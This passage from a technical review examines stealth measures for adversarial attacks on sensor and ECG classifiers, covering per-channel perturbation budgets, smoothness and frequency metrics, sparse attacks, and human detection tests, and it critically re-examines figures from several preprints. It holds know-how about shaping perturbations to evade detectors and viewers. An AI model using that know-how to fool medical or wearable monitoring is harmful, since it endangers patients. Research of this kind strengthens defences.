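where $\kappa$ sets the overall size. To get $\sigma_i$ they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and take the square root of the smaller value. A pixel in clear sky gets almost no allowance. Neither does a pixel on a straight horizontal or vertical edge, because the picture is uniform along the edge.

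In Croce and Hein's example image, two attacks each altered 2.7% of the pixels. The changes were clearly visible under one fixed limit for all pixels, but they judged the changes under the local limits to be imperceptible. This is only one image, but it shows that the visibility of a change can depend heavily on where it falls, even when the number of altered pixels stays the same. The local limits also made the attacks less successful, with a success rate of 50–70% on standard models, which Croce and Hein describe as lower than for commonly used attacks.

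A recording has only one direction, time, so the natural equivalent is the standard deviation over a few neighbouring readings of the same channel. Suppose this is 0.02 for an ankle channel while the wearer lies down and 1.5 while they run. A limit of a tenth of the local standard deviation allows changes of 0.002 at rest and 0.15 during the run. A fixed limit of 0.1 is five times the standard deviation at rest, which is far too generous, and a fifteenth of it during the run, which is probably too strict.

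Two details don't transfer as well to sensor data. First, the square root relies on pixel values between 0 and 1, where it raises small standard deviations more than large ones. On z-scored data, local standard deviations can exceed 1, and the square root would shrink those. Second, local variation includes real events. An ECG trace varies most around each heartbeat's main spike, so a locally scaled limit would permit the largest changes there, where a cardiologist is quite likely to look.

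### Do noisy sensors hide more?

Suppose one channel's readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another's with 0.05. Adding independent jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the noisy channel's standard deviation by 2%, to 0.51, and more than doubles the quiet channel's, to 0.11. A detector that compares each channel with its own normal variation would detect the change much more easily in the quiet channel.

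However, a sensor described as "noisy" is often just variable, and its variation may be predictable. The gyroscope on a runner's ankle swings widely, but most of the swing is real motion that repeats with every step and also appears in neighbouring channels. A detector that can predict this motion only has to check what remains, which may be very little. A sensor that is noisy during a run can also be quiet during sleep. Changing a noisy channel also gains an attacker nothing if the model's output doesn't depend on that channel.

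Erdemir and colleagues set limits on the change without using noise. They try giving larger limits to features that matter more to the classification, measured by correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a model's output. Other limits are based on the covariance of the data, and masks allow no change to features an attacker can't alter. They train models on perturbations within these limits to make the models resistant to them. The data are malware files, credit applications and spam accounts, so the results are only indirectly relevant to sensors.

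In adversarial training, how the perturbation energy was divided among features clearly mattered, even when the average L2 norm was roughly equal. On PDF malware, a model without this training resisted 11.1% of the attacks. Training with one uniform limit raised this to 87.4%, and training with covariance-based limits raised it to 92.9%. The gap was larger on some tests with spam data. With training perturbations of average L2 norm 1, the model trained under the uniform limit resisted 33.0% of FGSM attacks of size 1, while the model trained under covariance-based limits resisted 79.9%.

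Picking the right division in advance is harder. In the credit tests, training with correlation-based limits was the best of the uneven schemes at only two of the perturbation sizes tested, even though the attack used, LowProFool, also weights features by correlation.

### Guarantees with uneven limits

Per-channel budgets can also carry guarantees. Randomized smoothing normally adds equal noise to all channels. If channel $d$ instead gets Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_d$, dividing each channel by its $\sigma_d$ turns the problem back into the ordinary one. A two-class answer then can't change as long as

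$$\sum_d \frac{\|\delta_{\cdot,d}\|_2^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \big[\Phi^{-1}(p)\big]^2$$

With $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33. If only one channel changes, the L2 norm of its change can be up to 2.33 for a channel with noise of 1, and up to 0.58 for a channel with noise of 0.25.

These limits aren't independent, though, because changing one sensor's data leaves less of the total allowance for the others. Suppose a designer wants a separate limit for each of eight sensors, with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker reaches all eight limits at once. If the sensors share the allowance equally, each limit shrinks by a factor of √8, from 2.33 to 0.82 times that sensor's noise. This is a large reduction, so papers should specify whether their guarantee covers one sensor at its limit or all of them at once.

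In tests on spam data, Erdemir and colleagues certified 61.8% of samples with equal noise and 90.1% with noise shaped to the covariance of the legitimate accounts, using a model trained under covariance-based limits. The percentages refer to different sets of perturbations, so the higher one isn't necessarily a better result.

Another comparison in the paper uses linear programming instead of added noise, and its results are harder to interpret. The method certified 34.7% of samples under a uniform limit of 0.3 and 76.8% under correlation-based weights with the same nominal limit. The weights printed in the paper are all below 1, so the weighted set contains every perturbation in the uniform set and others, and should be harder to certify. Since the weighted set had the higher certification rate, the two limits were probably not on the same scale.

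### The allocation share and its baseline

For a group of channels $g$, such as all the gyroscopes, the allocation share is

$$a_g = \frac{\|\delta_g\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

where $\delta_g$ is the part of the perturbation that falls on those channels. The shares of separate groups that together cover the window add up to 1.

Each sensor's share of the change depends on the units. Suppose each gyroscope channel has a standard deviation of 50 degrees per second and each accelerometer channel has one of 2 m/s². An attack that shifts every reading on both kinds of sensor by 0.1 standard deviations adds 5 degrees per second to the gyroscope readings and 0.2 m/s² to the accelerometer readings. In raw units, the six gyroscope channels account for 99.8% of the change's energy across these two kinds of sensor. After z-scoring, they account for 40%, because they are 6 of the 15 channels and every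 channel changes by the same amount.

That 40% is the even-split baseline, the share the group would get if the change were spread equally over all channels. It equals the number of channels in the group divided by the total. A group's share is evidence of deliberate allocation only to the extent that it differs from this baseline or, better, from the share the same attack produces with its allocation rule switched off.

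### STAR-RL

In *STAR-RL*, a January 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kurniawan measures stealth by an allocation share. The attack targets an MHEALTH activity recogniser that is 94.2% accurate on unaltered data. A controller learns which of four existing attack methods to use on each window and targets the wrong activity that the recogniser is most likely to confuse with the true one. This is a fairly easy version of a targeted attack. Without that choice of target, the success rate falls from 95.20% to 89.80%.

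The stealth mechanism is based on the idea that noisy sensors hide a perturbation better. It classes gyroscopes and magnetometers as noisy and accelerometers and the ECG as reliable, then multiplies the perturbation by 1.5 on the noisy sensors and by 0.5 on the reliable ones. The stealth score is the share of the perturbation's energy that falls on the gyroscopes and magnetometers. Kurniawan reports a score of 51.35% and takes this as confirmation that the mechanism works.

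Gyroscopes and magnetometers make up 12 of the 23 channels, so an attack with no preference among channels would put 52.2% of its energy on them. STAR-RL put slightly less energy on them than that. The text calls the distribution "near-proportional", which partly concedes this, but describes the mechanism as successful in the same sentence.

The paper also describes a bar chart in which the noisy sensors have slightly higher perturbation magnitudes than the reliable ones. This may just reflect the ECG's two channels. Each group has four sensors, so the noisy ones average 12.8% of the energy per sensor and the reliable ones 12.2%. But the noisy sensors average less energy per channel than the reliable ones, 4.28% compared with 4.42%.

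The scaling factors make the score more puzzling. If they acted on an evenly spread change, the energy on the 12 noisy channels would grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 and the energy on the other 11 would shrink by a factor of 0.5² = 0.25. The score would be

$$\frac{12 \times 2.25}{12 \times 2.25 + 11 \times 0.25} \approx 91\%$$

To end up at 51.35% after scaling, the perturbation would have had to start with only about 10% of its energy on gyroscopes and magnetometers. This is possible if the recogniser depends mostly on accelerometers, but it seems more likely that later steps of the attack undid the scaling, or that the scaling never reached the final perturbation.

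A score for the same attack without the mechanism would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. It reports only that removing the mechanism changed the success rate from 95.20% to 94.80%, or two windows out of 500. That difference is negligible, because all 500 windows come from one volunteer and can overlap heavily. A mechanism that really halved the changes to the accelerometers would probably have made the attack succeed less often.

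The other attacks in the comparison, FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner (C&W), provide a substitute baseline. PGD refines a perturbation over many small steps within a fixed limit, and C&W searches for a small perturbation that fools the model. Kurniawan z-scores each channel, so dividing the L2 figures by √11,500 gives the typical change per reading in standard deviations. The SNR column assumes a window of average signal strength.

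| Attack | Success rate | L2 | RMS | SNR | Share on gyroscopes and magnetometers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.00% | 32.17 | 0.30 | 10.5 dB | 52.2% (inferred) |
| PGD | 88.60% | 19.74 | 0.18 | 14.7 dB | not reported |
| C&W | 69.00% | 5.32 | 0.05 | 26.1 dB | not reported |
| STAR-RL | 95.20% | 33.66 | 0.31 | 10.1 dB | 51.35% |

FGSM changes every reading by the same amount, and its L2 of 32.17 is exactly what a change of 0.3 on all 11,500 readings gives. The energy of the change is therefore split evenly across the channels, giving FGSM a score of 52.2%. By the paper's own measure, FGSM is slightly stealthier than STAR-RL, although it is the crudest attack in the table and has no stealth mechanism.

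STAR-RL also makes the largest changes of the four attacks. Their average energy is about 2.9 times that of PGD's changes and 40 times that of C&W's, though these ratios are rough because each average covers only the windows on which that attack succeeded. About 551 of STAR-RL's 1,133 units of energy fall on the accelerometers and the ECG, the sensors it was supposed to spare. That is more than the roughly 390 units PGD uses on all 23 channels together.

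Even if STAR-RL's mechanism had worked and its allocation score had been 91%, the same total energy would still have put about 105 units on the accelerometers and the ECG, nearly four times what C&W uses on the whole window. An attack can put a high share of its change on the noisy sensors and still change the reliable ones a lot, so an allocation score is hard to interpret without the total energy.

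A stealth report should also give the change in the worst channel, because two perturbations with the same score and total energy can change their worst channels by different amounts. For example, a perturbation might have an RMS of 0.1 over the window and a score of 91%. If the 91% is spread equally over the 12 gyroscope and magnetometer channels, each channel's readings move by about 0.13 standard deviations and its SNR is 17.6 dB. If it all falls on one magnetometer axis, that axis's readings move by 0.46 standard deviations and its SNR is 6.8 dB.

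The preprint doesn't test whether gyroscope and magnetometer readings hide perturbations well, and it gives no noise measurements for the eight sensors. Kurniawan argues that these readings have higher variance, but z-scoring gives every channel the same variance over the training data, so they could hide perturbations better only if noise made up a larger share of that variance. He concludes that the perturbations are more likely to evade detection systems, but he didn't run a detector or show the recordings to anyone. He also cites MMCert, a 2024 defence with provable guarantees for models that combine several kinds of input, but the recogniser in the experiment had no defences.

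### One sensor at a time

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, the December 2025 preprint on the same dataset, fixes the allocation in advance. It multiplies the perturbation by a mask that is 1 in the chosen sensor's columns and 0 everywhere else, so that sensor's allocation share is always 100%. The experiment covered all 96 pairs of the eight sensors and twelve target activities, with up to 50 windows per pair.

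The paper gives three reasons for attacking a single sensor. An attacker may have access to only one, coordinating changes across the body is difficult, and altering every sensor leaves a larger statistical footprint. The first two make sense regardless of stealth, but the third is an untested hypothesis about detectors.

The overall success rate of 96.46% hides some variation between sensors:

| Sensor | Success rate |
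|---|---|
| Accelerometers | 97.83% (chest) to 99.83% (ankle) |
| Gyroscopes | 96.67% to 99.00% |
| ECG | 92.33% |
| Magnetometers | 91.00% (wrist) to 95.50% (ankle) |

These figures suggest that an attacker who hid the change in the magnetometers would succeed slightly less often. They also show a weakness in the STAR-RL score. An attack on the ankle magnetometer alone would score 100% for stealth, and one on the ankle accelerometer alone would score 0%, regardless of the size of the change.

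A perturbation made for one sensor usually fails on another. When the researchers applied one to a different sensor of the same type, it worked 28–42% of the time, and across types the rate fell to about 3%. An attacker therefore can't move a finished perturbation to a sensor where it would be less noticeable and expect the same effect. The transfer rates measure how the recogniser responds, not whether the sensors disagree. They therefore aren't evidence for checking sensors against each other, although the preprint uses them that way and such checks may well be useful.

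The size of the changes is harder to determine because the paper's scaling is unclear. If the limit of 0.6 applies to data scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can move any reading between 0.4 and 0.6 to any value in the channel's range. If the channel's standard deviation is 0.15 on this scale, the limit is four standard deviations, compared with a typical change of 0.31 for STAR-RL. It would be unreasonable to call such a limit "small", although a successful attack might use only part of it.

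We can't tell from the reported norms how much of its limit PGD used. A limit of 0.6 per reading caps the L2 norm at 23.2 for a three-axis sensor's 1,500 readings and at 19.0 for the ECG's 1,000. The paper reports an average of 24.7 for PGD, which exceeds both. Either the attack exceeded its limit, or the limit was set on scaled data and the norms were computed in other units.

If those other units are the raw ones, a typical change of about 0.6 degrees per second would be barely noticeable on a gyroscope that measures up to 500, while a change of 0.6 m/s² is about 6% of gravity and would stand out in accelerometer data from the chest of someone lying still. Averaging norms over sensors that report in m/s², degrees per second and millivolts gives a number with no unit, and the change could be large on one sensor and tiny on another.

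If the norms are on the 0-to-1 scale after all, the 96.46% figure is a useful estimate of what an attacker can do after taking over one sensor, but it is little help in judging whether anyone would notice.

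## The shape of the change over time

Two changes to the same channel can have the same energy, and so the same SNR and allocation share, but look very different. One might be a single spike and the other a slight rise that lasts half the window.

### Four shapes with equal energy

Four different perturbations of a z-scored channel of 100 readings can each have an energy of 1. A spike adds 1 to a single reading in the middle. A step adds 0.141 to each of the last 50 readings, a drift adds an amount that rises evenly from 0 to 0.173, and a jitter alternately adds and subtracts 0.1.

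| Measure | Spike | Step | Drift | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Altered readings | 1 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total variation | 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 19.8 |
| Roughness | 0.061 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Energy in lowest quarter of frequencies | 25% | 99% | 100% | 0.3% |

For all four shapes, the length of the altered segment, measured from the first altered reading to the last, equals the number of altered readings. The two can differ for other shapes. For example, altering only the first and last readings gives a count of 2 and a segment length of 100.

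A count also ignores size. Adding 0.0001 to the other 99 readings would raise the spike's count from 1 to 100. For this reason Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, a study of images, prefer softer measures such as Hoyer's:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of readings, and $H$ is 1 if only one reading changes and 0 if all change by the same amount. The 99 tiny additions would lower the spike's $H$ only to 0.999.

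Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring entries of the perturbation, and roughness averages the squared second differences:

$$\text{TV} = \sum_t |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \qquad s = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_t (\delta_{t-1} - 2\delta_t + \delta_{t+1})^2$$

In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted the roughness formula from spline smoothing because they found no existing measure for time series. The formula gives zero for any straight line, so it doesn't detect the drift.

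The last row of the table uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes the perturbation as a sum of $T$ cosine waves, from a constant level up to the fastest possible oscillation. With suitable scaling, the squared coefficients $w_k^2$ add up to the perturbation energy, and the share in the lowest quarter is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{k < T/4} w_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

A spike contains all frequencies almost equally, so a quarter of its energy falls in the lowest quarter of them.

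If a lower number means a stealthier change, the spike is the stealthiest of the four by count, the step by total variation and the jitter by low-frequency energy. Each measure can suit a particular alarm. An alarm that compares the averages of the two halves of the window would respond most to the step, which moves them apart by 0.141, compared with 0.02 for the spike and 0 for the jitter. An alarm that sums the differences between neighbouring readings would respond most to the jitter, at least on a smooth recording. An alarm that checks each reading separately would respond most to the spike.

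A person looking at a flat line would probably notice the spike first, then the jitter, then the step, but no measure in the table ranks them in that order. On a plot where one standard deviation takes up 60 pixels, the spike is 60 pixels tall, the jitter turns the line into a band 12 pixels thick, and the step moves the line by about 8 pixels.

### Distance after time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW), the stretch-tolerant distance in Liu and colleagues' guarantees, finds the best match by filling in a table of cumulative costs. With squared differences as the cost, each entry is

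$$C_{i,j} = (x_i - x'_j)^2 + \min(C_{i-1,j},\; C_{i,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j-1})$$

The DTW distance is the square root of the last entry. It can't exceed the L2 distance, because leaving both series unstretched is always an option.

The DTW distance depends on the recording as well as the perturbation. On a flat recording, stretching doesn't reduce the distance, which is 1 for all four shapes. On a recording that climbs by 0.01 per reading, the distance stays at about 1 for the jitter and falls to 0.94 for the spike, 0.40 for the drift and 0.36 for the step. Raising part of a steady climb is much the same as making it happen earlier, so DTW can match most of the step by stretching time.

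Using dynamic time warping (DTW) to discount differences in timing is sensible if timing doesn't matter, but *Experimental Comparison of Representation Methods and Distance Measures for Time Series Data* (2010) warns that extended warping can produce pathological matches that distort the true similarity. The evidence for DTW also comes mostly from classification. *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification* (2014) describes earlier work in which DTW matched or beat the other measures tested, but those studies judged it by how well it sorted recordings into classes, which is a different question from whether people notice a change.

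Pialla and colleagues used DTW for a task that suits it better, checking whether an alteration had changed a recording's true class. They gave each altered recording the class of its nearest neighbour under DTW. On most of the roughly 20 datasets they tested, the class usually stayed the same, but on three, all the altered recordings were assigned to a single class.

### The case for smooth changes

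Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, argued that attacks borrowed from images leave sawtooth patterns and spikes that people can easily see in a time series. To reduce these, they penalised the perturbation's total variation. The 2023 journal version compares this smoothed attack with four others on 128 single-channel datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification.

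The penalty lowered the attack's success rate on nearly all the datasets. Overall, the attack succeeded about as often as the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM repeatedly, and it usually needed a smaller L2 norm.

There is little evidence on visibility. Pialla and colleagues made two visual checks, both relying on their own judgment. In the first, they plotted one recording from the Beef dataset and judged that only the smoothed perturbation was unnoticeable. It also had the largest L2 norm of the perturbations they compared, so a larger perturbation can be less noticeable. In the second, they plotted altered recordings of digits written in the air and saw no difference from the originals, although the attack had succeeded on 82.9% of the recordings.

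They also trained a small neural network to tell altered recordings from originals, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attack | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|
| BIM | 61.99% |
| Unsmoothed version, clipped | 56.97% |
| Unsmoothed version | 56.50% |
| C&W | 55.70% |
| Smoothed version | 54.53% |

The paper presents this as proof that smooth changes are better at fooling detectors. But BIM differs from the smoothed attack in more than smoothness. The fairest comparison is with the unsmoothed version, which lacks only the total-variation penalty, and the gap there is two percentage points. Clipping made the unsmoothed attack smoother by the paper's measure, yet slightly easier to detect. With a detector this weak, small differences are not strong evidence.

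The roughness measure also depends on a perturbation's size as well as its shape. Halving a perturbation cuts its roughness to a quarter without changing its shape. C&W has no smoothness penalty but ranked third for smoothness, perhaps because its changes were small. Dividing roughness by the mean squared change would remove the effect of size.

### The case for fast, local changes

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to notice level shifts such as square waves, so their attack, SFAttack, filters out the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies. It also concentrates the change on a segment that helps to distinguish the classes.

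The change is only loosely "local", since it may alter every reading. The chosen segment is half the length of the recording, and the other half gets a change with a tenth of the norm, so about 99% of the energy falls in the chosen half before filtering.

Filtering by frequency also spreads a change over time. Removing the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the spike in the example leaves a spike of about 0.75 with ripples across the rest of the window. Conversely, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) notes that small edits to a few frequencies can produce large spikes in time. A band limit therefore needs to be paired with a separate limit on the largest change.

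Gu and colleagues tested heartbeat, gesture and speech-sound data from the UCR archive against three classifiers, and compared SFAttack with six other attacks, including the smoothed attack from Pialla's group. These are the heartbeat results for one classifier, a temporal convolutional network:

| Attack | Success rate | L2 | DTW | Low-frequency norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.23% | 15.82 | 215.74 | 4.86 |
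| BIM | 78.30% | 14.90 | 244.18 | 4.58 |
| Smoothed attack | 80.42% | 14.25 | 209.61 | 5.02 |
| SFAttack | 83.47% | 10.34 | 150.50 | 2.27 |

SFAttack had the lowest L2, DTW and low-frequency figures in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. In a test on heartbeat data with another classifier, removing the filter more than doubled the low-frequency norm, from 2.41 to 5.39. Replacing the chosen segment with a random one raised the L2 norm from 13.25 to 15.28.

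Even here, the measures don't always rank attacks in the same order. BIM has a smaller L2 norm than FGSM but a larger DTW distance. The DTW figures are far above the L2 figures. This is impossible with the squared costs used above, so the paper must define DTW differently, perhaps with summed absolute differences.

The low-frequency column is harder to explain. FGSM's 4.86 out of 15.82 is about 9% of its energy. If the measure covers the lowest quarter of frequencies, an even spread would put 25% there, so FGSM's changes would be mostly high-frequency. Yet the paper criticises FGSM for making mostly low-frequency changes. On the same assumption, SFAttack's figure should be zero, because its filter removes that whole band. A narrower band would also give SFAttack zero, and a wider one would make FGSM's 9% even harder to reconcile with the criticism.

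The overall sizes of the changes are also puzzling. With a limit of 0.25 per reading, FGSM could reach an L2 norm of 15.82 only on a recording of at least 4,000 readings, and the archive's heartbeat recordings are much shorter. The figures may still rank the attacks correctly, but we can't judge from them how visible any of the attacks was. Gu and colleagues didn't test the attacks on viewers either.

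### Why the two views disagree

Both groups are reacting to much the same pattern, so they disagree less than it seems. Attacks such as FGSM and BIM tend to push readings to the upper or lower limit, which produces a wave with flat tops and sharp edges. Pialla and colleagues object to the edges, but smoothing them leaves a slow wave. Gu and colleagues object to the flat tops, and filtering out this slow part leaves a fast oscillation.

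The choice of metric explains much of the remaining disagreement. Each paper measures stealth with a quantity close to the one its attack was designed to reduce. In the four-shape example, jitter has by far the highest total variation and the lowest share of low-frequency energy, so each side can pick a metric that favors its preferred shape. An established measure of smoothness might settle the matter, but Duhme and colleagues found none for adversarial perturbations. They proposed several for images, based on how much blurring changes a perturbation.

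The type of signal probably matters as well. A band-by-band SNR shows how, by comparing the energy of the recording and the perturbation separately in each band $b$:

$$\text{SNR}_b = 10 \log_{10} \frac{E_b(X)}{E_b(\delta)}$$

Suppose two recordings of 100 readings both have an energy of 100, so the step and the jitter both have an overall SNR of 20 dB. One recording is smooth, with 99.9% of its energy in the lowest quarter of frequencies, and the other is noise-like, with its energy spread evenly. The table gives each perturbation's SNR in the band where it is least hidden.

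| Recording | Step | Jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 11 dB | −10 dB |
| Noise-like | 14 dB | 19 dB |

The jitter is far easier to pick out in the smooth recording, but the step is easier to pick out in the noise-like one. The approach in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda et al., 2022) fits this result because it builds the perturbation mainly from frequencies already present in the data, without favoring slow or fast changes as such.

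Signal type can't explain the whole disagreement, because Pialla and colleagues tested all 128 datasets in the archive that Gu and colleagues drew on. But the only direct visual comparison in the smooth-perturbation paper used one recording, and a different recording might have given a different impression.

Plot scale could also affect how visible a change looks. Squeezing 100 readings into 50 pixels of width turns jitter into a slightly thicker line but leaves a step just as tall. Stretching the plot makes the individual zigzags visible. Neither paper varied the scale, so its effect on their judgements is unknown. The choice of metric and the type of signal seem to be more likely explanations, but only a viewing test with smooth and noisy recordings could confirm this.

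### Altering as few readings as possible

An older approach to hiding a change is to limit the number of readings altered. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2023) presents such an attack and reports that the detection rate fell from 100% to 6.8% "in some cases".

The 6.8% comes from gesture recordings with three channels of 315 readings and a small recurrent network called an LSTM. The 100% belongs to three other black-box attacks on the same network. Results for a second network, a convolutional one (CNN), are more impressive:

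| Attack | LSTM: success | LSTM: detected | CNN: success | CNN: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA (black-box) | 19.3% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| AutoZOOM (black-box) | 19.3% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD (white-box) | 21.6% | 27.3% | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| Sparse attack (black-box) | 27.3% | 6.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

PGD was already down to 27.3% on the LSTM, so the drop from 100% depends on a weak comparison. The 6.8% detection rate is only 6 of the 88 test windows. The attack succeeded on 24 windows, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 6 detected windows were among them, so the detector might have caught anywhere from none to a quarter of the successful attacks. On the CNN, all 88 attacks succeeded and the detector caught 5. The average detection rate over five networks was 14.3%.

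The detector follows a design for patient records from *RADAR* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020). It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained only on clean data. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is large, if the classifier gives a different answer for the reconstruction, or if the classifier is unsure about the reconstruction. *RADAR* suggests setting each threshold so that, for example, 95% of clean records pass. Together, three such checks would flag between 5% and 15% of clean records. Ding and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. If they used that setting, the rate could have matched or exceeded their 6.8%, and the detector may have done no better than chance.

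Detection also depends on how this detector measures reconstruction error. If the autoencoder reproduced the clean recording perfectly, the error would equal the perturbation. Summing the absolute errors would then give 1 for the spike and 10 for the jitter, while taking the largest would give 1 for the spike and 0.1 for the jitter. A sparse attack is therefore harder to detect than a spread-out one when the detector uses the sum, but easier when it uses the maximum.

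Ding and colleagues justify sparsity by arguing that an attack can evade the detector only if its L2 norm stays below about 0.08. They calculate that altering one in fifty readings would allow changes about 50 times larger, but they divide the norm by the number of readings instead of by the square root of that number. The correct factor is √50, or about 7, which is still useful to an attacker.

Where the changes fall clearly matters, not just how many readings are altered. When the researchers chose the same number of positions at random, the average detection rate rose from 14.3% to 49.8%, and the success rate fell from 57.5% to 27.5%. However, the random attack may also have made larger changes because it was less effective.

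The usual objection to sparse attacks is that even one altered reading can be obvious in a line plot. Pialla and colleagues add that fooling a model through a single reading takes an extreme value. This is a strong argument against a true one-point attack, but the AAAI attack can alter up to 100 positions by at most 0.3 each. Whether someone would notice depends on the recording. An isolated change of 0.3 stands out if neighbouring readings normally differ by 0.02, but would be hard to find if they normally differ by 0.5. The detection rates don't show whether a person would notice the changes in a plot, because the detector doesn't use one.

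### From one window to the next

All of these measures leave out the readings before and after the window. An offset of 0.1 on every reading in a window has zero total variation within that window, but it creates a jump of 0.1 at each end if the neighbouring readings are unaltered.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises existing attacks on forecasting models for generating a separate perturbation for each input. Such an attack on the activity recogniser's overlapping windows could assign ten different values to the same reading, although a sensor can report only one. A smoothness figure averaged over these windows is calculated from recordings that could not all have come from the same sensor stream.

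## Whether a person would notice

Pialla's group and Gu's group disagree about which changes people would spot, and neither ran a test with independent viewers. A few other researchers have shown people altered ECGs, which they chose because doctors read ECGs by eye. These studies are small, and their questions differ so much that one study can't substitute for another.

### What there is to notice

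A person might notice an alteration in a plotted trace, a number on a dashboard, the behaviour of a machine or a sound. They might also notice whatever the attacker used to disturb the sensor. An alteration can be obvious in one of these and absent from another, so each needs its own test.

Suppose a bedside monitor calculates heart rate from the time between the tall spikes in an ECG. Altering the signal between the spikes could make a plotted trace look odd but leave the displayed heart rate at 72, so a nurse who sees only the number would not notice the change.

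The system's behaviour can also reveal an attack when the recording looks normal. A wearer lying in bed will probably notice if their watch logs a run. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) mentions pacemakers and defibrillators as possible targets of altered ECGs. A patient who receives an unnecessary shock will notice it, however small the change to the data. To measure whether people notice, an experimenter would need them to use the device while it produces a mix of right and wrong outputs.

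Sound also needs its own method, because a technician listening to a pump can't compare two versions side by side, as a viewer can with two plots. In ABX, a common listening test, the listener hears A, then B, then a repeat of one of them, and says which was repeated. Guessing gives 50%, as it does with two plots, but the score also depends on the listener's memory.

Someone who never looks at the trace might still notice an attacker who is interfering with the sensor from nearby. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, distinguish this kind of attacker from one who edits a stored ECG. They use the duration of the interference as a proxy for the risk of being noticed, reasoning that less time at the scene means less exposure. That seems fair, but they ran the experiment in software, so it didn't test whether anyone would notice the attacker.

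Many sensor streams, which can include ECGs, have no viewer. In 2019, Han and colleagues expected tens of millions of Americans to be wearing single-lead ECG devices by the end of that year, and considered it impractical for clinicians to analyse so many recordings. For these streams, a viewing test can estimate what an investigator might find afterwards, but not whether anyone would notice an attack at the time.

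### Measuring whether people can tell

In a side-by-side test, the viewer sees an altered recording next to the original and picks the altered one. Guessing is correct 50% of the time. In a single-item test, the viewer sees one recording and decides whether it is altered. The single-item test is closer to ordinary use, where nobody has the original for comparison, but the answers depend on how suspicious the viewer is as well as on what they can see.

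The sensitivity index, d-prime, separates the two. It uses the viewer's hit rate $H$, the share of altered recordings they call altered, and their false-alarm rate $F$, the share of unaltered recordings they call altered:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

A viewer who can't tell adversarial examples from clean ones has a $d'$ of 0. With a $d'$ of 1, a viewer who favors neither answer classifies 69% of items correctly when shown one at a time.

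Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, gives enough detail for a worked example. Six medical professionals judged whether plotted heartbeats were natural or computer-generated. For one kind of alteration, they answered "computer-generated" in 108 of 180 judgements, a hit rate of 60%. They gave the same answer in 38 of 78 judgements of natural heartbeats, a false-alarm rate of 48.7%. So

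$$d' = 0.253 - (-0.032) = 0.285$$

The readers rejected natural heartbeats almost as often as altered ones, so the hit rate alone makes them look more skilled than they were. A more suspicious reader with the same $d'$ could catch 90% of the altered heartbeats while wrongly flagging 84% of the natural ones.

The percentage of correct answers would be even more misleading here. Of the 219 heartbeats in Wessell's results, 206 were altered, so a reader who called every heartbeat computer-generated would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 56% for the actual readers.

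For a side-by-side test with a proportion $P$ of correct answers, the formula is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

A $d'$ of 1 gives 76% in this test, compared with 69% on single items. The same viewers can produce different percentages for the same alteration, so a paper that reports only the percentage needs to specify the task.

A score close to chance is weak evidence of imperceptibility if the test was short. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists each sorted 50 ECGs into real and generated, and scored 52%, 44% and 44%. The generated ECGs were reconstructions, not attacks. A reader who is right 60% of the time would still score 52% or less on 50 items about one time in six. The three scores together are more convincing than any one of them. A claim of imperceptibility should come with an upper limit on $d'$, because a small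 enough test can easily fail to show that readers do better than guessing.

### Scale, channels and expertise

Whether a person notices a change can depend on the scale of the plot. ECG attacks often limit the change to any one reading to 10 microvolts, according to *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025). On ECG paper at the usual scale of 10 mm per millivolt, that is 0.1 mm, roughly the thickness of a fine line. At ten times the magnification, it is 1 mm. Printed ECGs also vary in layout. *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* lists differences in the arrangement of the 12 leads, the grid, the calibration marks and the spacing between traces.

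Automatic scaling can bias a side-by-side test in a subtler way. Plotting software often fits the vertical axis to the highest and lowest readings, so if an alteration adds one spike that doubles the range, the rest of the trace appears at half its usual height. Viewers could then pick the altered recording because it looks squashed, without noticing the spike. Using the original's axis for both plots avoids this.

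Showing more channels leaves less room for each. On a screen 1,080 pixels tall that shows six standard deviations of a single channel, a change of 0.1 standard deviations moves the line by 18 pixels. If 23 channels share the screen, the same change moves it by less than one pixel.

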